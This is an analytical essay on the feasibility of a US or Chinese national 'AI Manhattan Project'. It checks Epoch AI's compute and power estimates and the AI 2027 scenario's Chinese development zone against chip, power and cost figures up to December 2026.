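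Aschenbrenner argues that AI far beyond human ability would decide wars, so no government would leave it to a start-up. He thinks a private lab probably couldn't stop Chinese spies from copying a finished model, and that a chief executive shouldn't command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. He also hopes that a single project could pause for safety tests when competing labs would feel they had to keep going.

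The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted the executive to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels for government orders. The recommendation doesn't specify a sum or call for chips to be pooled. Its contracts and ratings would give the project priority for new hardware, which is a form of allocation, but several companies could each spend the money on their own chips.

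Military importance alone doesn't make such a project inevitable. Electricity, steel and jet engines are essential to armed forces too, and governments mostly buy them from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state has controlled. The disagreement is about whether a trained model is already a weapon. If an army can use it only after adding secret data, software and equipment, the government can guard those and buy the rest. If the model is a weapon as soon as training ends, one stolen copy is a disaster, and Aschenbrenner has a much stronger case. Large training clusters also give governments something to control, as uranium enrichment plants do.

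So far the US government has acted more like a customer. It has bought AI services, discussed taking shares in the labs and disputed contract terms with Anthropic, but it hasn't merged the labs or moved their researchers to a secret site. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, and the version of his project in which the labs work with the government as Boeing does might be hard to distinguish from a very large contract.

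### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate what a national AI project could train. In their scenario, the government starts the project, consolidates private compute and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assume that money and political support are plentiful and examine the physical limits, without recommending or predicting such a project.

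The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo-era spending on NASA peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho put 80% of the larger budget into hardware for three years. Their starting price works out at about $45,000 for each H100, and they assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) ÷ $45,000 ≈ 17.3 million H100e

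They then run the chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation, using the H100's 8-bit rate:

17.3 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The Manhattan-sized budget would give half as much.

Their other method starts from chips the industry would sell anyway. Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, multiply it by the American share of the world's compute and write off old chips over four years. This gives hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and a stock of 27 million H100e. They say this stock could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but the first method's assumptions give 1.8 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline figure of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run by the end of 2027.

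Such a run would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest at the time of the estimate. It would arrive about two years earlier than the existing trend implies. Half of the total FLOP comes from using 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, which the earlier 100-day examples assume, 27 million H100e would perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP.

Berg and Ho also consider a project that pools existing compute without building any faster. They estimate that this would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. The compute used in frontier training runs was growing by about that factor each year, so the country would gain roughly a year.

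### Seventeen months later

The budget no longer looks extraordinary. Three years of Apollo-scale spending would total $732 billion, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720–740 billion in capital projects in 2026 alone. Some of the companies' spending pays for warehouses and other things, but Berg and Ho's hardware price was also high. At Abilene's cost of about $30,600 per H100e, including the buildings, $732 billion would buy 24 million H100e instead of 17 million.

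The chips have also come early. If the industry has sold 50 million H100e by the end of 2026 and 72% of them are in the United States, the country will have 36 million. Installation takes one or two quarters, so about 23 to 29 million will be running. Berg and Ho expected 27 million by the end of 2027. They also left out Google's TPUs, so their count would have been too low even if Nvidia's sales had followed the trend exactly.

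A national project's spending would therefore add much less than seemed likely in 2025. With memory and advanced packaging in short supply, another $244 billion a year would mostly bid up the price of chips that American companies were already trying to buy. Berg and Ho acknowledge ignoring this effect.

Pooling still offers a large gain, and the later data roughly support their figure. OpenAI used the most compute of any lab at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100e. The five largest labs together used 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, and the United States had 11 or 12 million H100e running, six to seven times as much. A gain of four to five times would require pooling all the labs' compute and much of their parent companies'.

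A national project would gain less from pooling compute if a private lab had already concentrated a large share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's compute in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total. If a single lab reached 20% of the world's compute, pooling all the compute in the United States would give it less than four times as much.

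Berg and Ho also assume that the run uses every chip. The earlier estimate was that the best-equipped American company could use about 26% of the country's AI capacity in a run spread over several sites. If the national project could use only that share of the 23 to 29 million H100e, it would have 6 to 7.5 million, enough for 4–5 × 10^28 FLOP at 8 bits. That is a quarter of the headline figure, but still about 100 times Grok 3's training compute.

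### Is 7.4 gigawatts enough?

The weakest part of the estimate is electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. They start from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that new hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year. Without the efficiency gains, the total would be:

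27 million × (10,200 W ÷ 8) × 1.1 ≈ 38 gigawatts

Buying most of the chips in 2026 and 2027 might halve this. The rest of the reduction seems to come from the 40% utilisation rate, which they list among their power assumptions. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, they made a mistake, because utilisation measures how much useful arithmetic a chip does. A chip running at 40% of its peak rate spends much of its time waiting for data but still draws most of its full power. Removing the factor raises the requirement to 18.5 gigawatts.

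OpenAI's fleet is a useful check. At the end of 2025 it had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e, or about 1,090 watts each. Newer chips need much less:

| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho's published figure | 270 | 7.4 GW |
| The same without the utilisation factor | 690 | 18.5 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 29 GW |
| Chips planned for Doña Ana County | 430 | 12 GW |

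The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100e draw more than 10 gigawatts, or at least 670 watts each. That figure probably covers only the chips, so a whole site would need more. A fleet bought between 2025 and 2027 would fall between the Doña Ana figure and OpenAI's, and 18 gigawatts is a reasonable middle estimate.

This error matters most for a project that wants all its chips in one place. Berg and Ho thought the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants planned for 2027 would be enough. If not, they thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to take power from existing plants near Abilene, or near Homer City in Pennsylvania, but the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. Even the site in Ohio, which should have about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, won't be complete until 2032. The error would barely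 affect a project that left the chips where they are, because those chips already have power.

### The fictional zone at Tianwan

The Chinese model comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month story about the race to build AI more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that much of it is guesswork. The details on compute rest on calculations in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

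In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). China's leader, who has neglected AI software in favour of manufacturing, decides to nationalise AI research. Other companies have to join a collective led by the country's top AI company, called DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station. By February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e and draws 2 gigawatts. It holds 40% of the country's compute, which implies a national total of 5 million H100e.

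Kokotajlo and colleagues say the shares aren't higher because much of the existing hardware runs recommendation systems and other services, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. Some buyers have already ordered chips for other purposes. At first the companies mainly share ideas while they finish their own projects. By the end of 2026 they also share models and divide the work, with one campus training a model while others generate data or run experiments.

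The fictional state therefore controls the allocation of new chips and some of the scheduling, and it can use the zone for a very large single training run. Mixed chips and immature software slow the collective down until a stolen American model helps fix the code within about a month. The scenario assumes an easy fix for a problem that DeepSeek and Huawei's engineers could not solve in 2025.

### What China had done by December 2026

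The forecast was better on chips than on politics:

| Assumption in the story | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 million H100e in China in mid-2026 | About 2.2 million by the official count |
| Huawei adds 800,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026 | About 880,000 in calendar 2026 |
| Smugglers bring in 450,000 H100e in that year | About 660,000 in all years to the end of 2025 |
| Legal imports add 250,000 H100e in that year | Very few until August 2026, then perhaps 70,000–100,000 |
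| Almost half of all compute serves one collective | Companies keep separate fleets |
| Over 80% of new chips go to one zone | Chips go to many companies and sites |

The Huawei forecast was close for one made in April 2025, though it and the actual figures cover slightly different periods. The forecast for legal imports was less accurate, partly because Beijing itself kept Nvidia's chips out.

No real equivalent of AI 2027's fictional zone has appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei based its 2026 sales forecast on orders from firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. To send 80% of new chips to one place, the state would have had to cancel most of those orders. Beijing plans instead to have many data centres linked by 2028. Power-grid upgrades could raise the plan's cost from 2 trillion to more than 5 trillion yuan, according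 to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build a national AI data center*. Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned size of 1.4 million H100 equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000, a twentieth of the fictional zone's total.

Suppose that Beijing had followed the story anyway and sent 80% of Huawei's output to Tianwan from July 2026. At the 2026 rate of production, eight months would have provided:

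880,000 × 8/12 × 0.8 ≈ 470,000 H100e

That is less than a quarter of the 2 million in the story, and nearly half would be 950PR chips, which are poorly suited to training. The site would still need about 1 gigawatt with the inefficient Chinese chip assumed earlier.

The gap would widen quickly after that. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 and China to have about 13% of them. He expects 90% of the Chinese compute to be used for AGI, which would be nearly 12 million H100e, more than the official target for the whole country in 2030. Dean gives the share of Chinese compute already devoted to AGI as 20% in one place and 40% in another. He assumed that smuggling would remain large and that Chinese production would roughly keep pace with the rest of the world. However, China's share by location was about 10% by October 2026, and Huawei is likely to lose ground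 to Nvidia as its stock of foreign memory runs out.

### The Chinese pool on Epoch AI's assumptions

Berg and Ho's method works equally well for China. On Epoch AI's figures, which leave out smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of it trained one model for 100 days, the total would be:

1.1 million × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP

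This is a twenty-fifth of what the same formula gives for Berg and Ho's 27 million H100e, although theirs is a forecast for two years later. It is about a tenth of the figure for the 11 or 12 million H100e running in the United States at the end of 2025. By this count, China's entire pool was smaller than the fleet OpenAI was using.

Higher counts raise the result in proportion:

| Chinese pool | H100e | 100-day run, 8 bits (FLOP) | 100-day run, 16 bits (FLOP) |
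|---|---|---|---|
| Official sales and Huawei, end of 2025 | 1.1 million | 7.5 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| With smuggled chips and smaller makers | 2.0 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 6.8 × 10^27 |
| ChinaTalk's total, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 9.6 × 10^27 |
| The 2.0 million plus Huawei's 2026 output | 2.9 million | 2.0 × 10^28 | 9.9 × 10^27 |
| Half of that 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 9.9 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^27 |

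The 16-bit column is safer to use for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired more than 300,000 Nvidia A100 and A800 chips. These chips can do 8-bit arithmetic only on whole numbers, which is of little use for training large models.

The row for 2026 leaves out chips smuggled that year, the H200s and new chips from smaller makers, so China's true stock could be well above 3 million H100e by the end of the year. If OpenAI's computing power only keeps pace with its compute budget, which Epoch AI says roughly triples in 2026, OpenAI will end the year with about 5 million H100e. Even if China pooled every chip within its borders, it would probably still have less compute than OpenAI.

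The 50% share needs care. In *AI 2027* it is the compute that works for the collective, on everything from experiments to generating data. Dean assumes that a leading company uses about 40% of its compute for training in 2026. Applying that to half of China's 2.9 million H100e gives:

2.9 million × 0.5 × 0.4 = 580,000 H100e

In 100 days these could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits. They make up a fifth of the stock, which is within the earlier estimate of a tenth to a quarter. Dean gets this share by dividing up a company's work, though, while the earlier estimate came from looking at sites and networks. The corresponding American run, on 6 to 7.5 million H100e, would use 2–2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, at least ten times as much.

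### The costs of pooling

Epoch AI and AI 2027 both treat compute mainly as something to buy or move, and say little about what its present users would lose. OpenAI uses about half of its fleet to serve around a billion people. In a July presentation, it gave its annual revenue as $36 billion. Losing its customers for 100 days would therefore cost it about $10 billion in sales, and some of them would switch to competitors permanently. Google and Meta would also lose chips they use to select advertisements and videos. Renting 27 million H100e for 100 days at the average rate OpenAI paid in 2025 would cost about $118 billion. Newer chips should be cheaper to rent, but the total could still be comparable to a year of the Manhattan-sized budget.

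Idle chips wouldn't replace the computing capacity a government took for a national project. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model by Emberson and Sevilla in which the world's capacity to serve AI models grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. They consider the two rates difficult to compare directly, but a government that removed a large share of the supply would almost certainly cause shortages.

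Preparatory experiments also need compute. Labs test designs and data on smaller models before committing months of work to a large one. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* presents new evidence that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024. Dean allocates only 6% of a leading company's compute to research experiments in 2026, which looks too low, though he calls this figure a best guess. Berg and Ho mention the time such experiments take but don't set aside any chips for them. A project could run the experiments at sites unsuitable for the main run, but it would need the results before that run began.

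Staff cost less than chips, but a government would find them harder to requisition. Aschenbrenner would subject the core researchers to extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. In *AI 2027*, only about 200 company employees and 50 officials know the full abilities of the best American model, and Chinese researchers are due to move into the country's Centralized Development Zone. Some people would accept those conditions out of patriotism or for the chance to work with so much compute. Others would resign, and the US government can't use the Defense Production Act to keep them.

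Secrecy also makes it harder to pool chips in different places. In AI 2027's fictional scenario, the Chinese zone closes its outside connections, which helps it survive American cyberattacks. A real zone that did so couldn't exchange gradients with other sites or use those sites to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The American company in the scenario instead keeps the fast links between its campuses and adds encryption and monitoring. A state that wants the strongest protection has to fit the training run into one isolated site and supply all the power there. It would also have trouble hiding the site, since Epoch AI followed the construction of Abilene from satellite images and permits.

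Time may be the hardest constraint to overcome. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but Aschenbrenner recounts that the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. Berg and Ho's plan spreads its purchases over three years, and more than half of the time between its publication and the end of 2027 has passed without a project. A government would have to start a 100-day training run by about 22 September 2027 to finish it that year, which leaves less than ten months to obtain the chips, connect them, adapt the software and complete the experiments. Berg and Ho point out that even OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much smaller step up in scale, took longer and needed more work than its developers expected.
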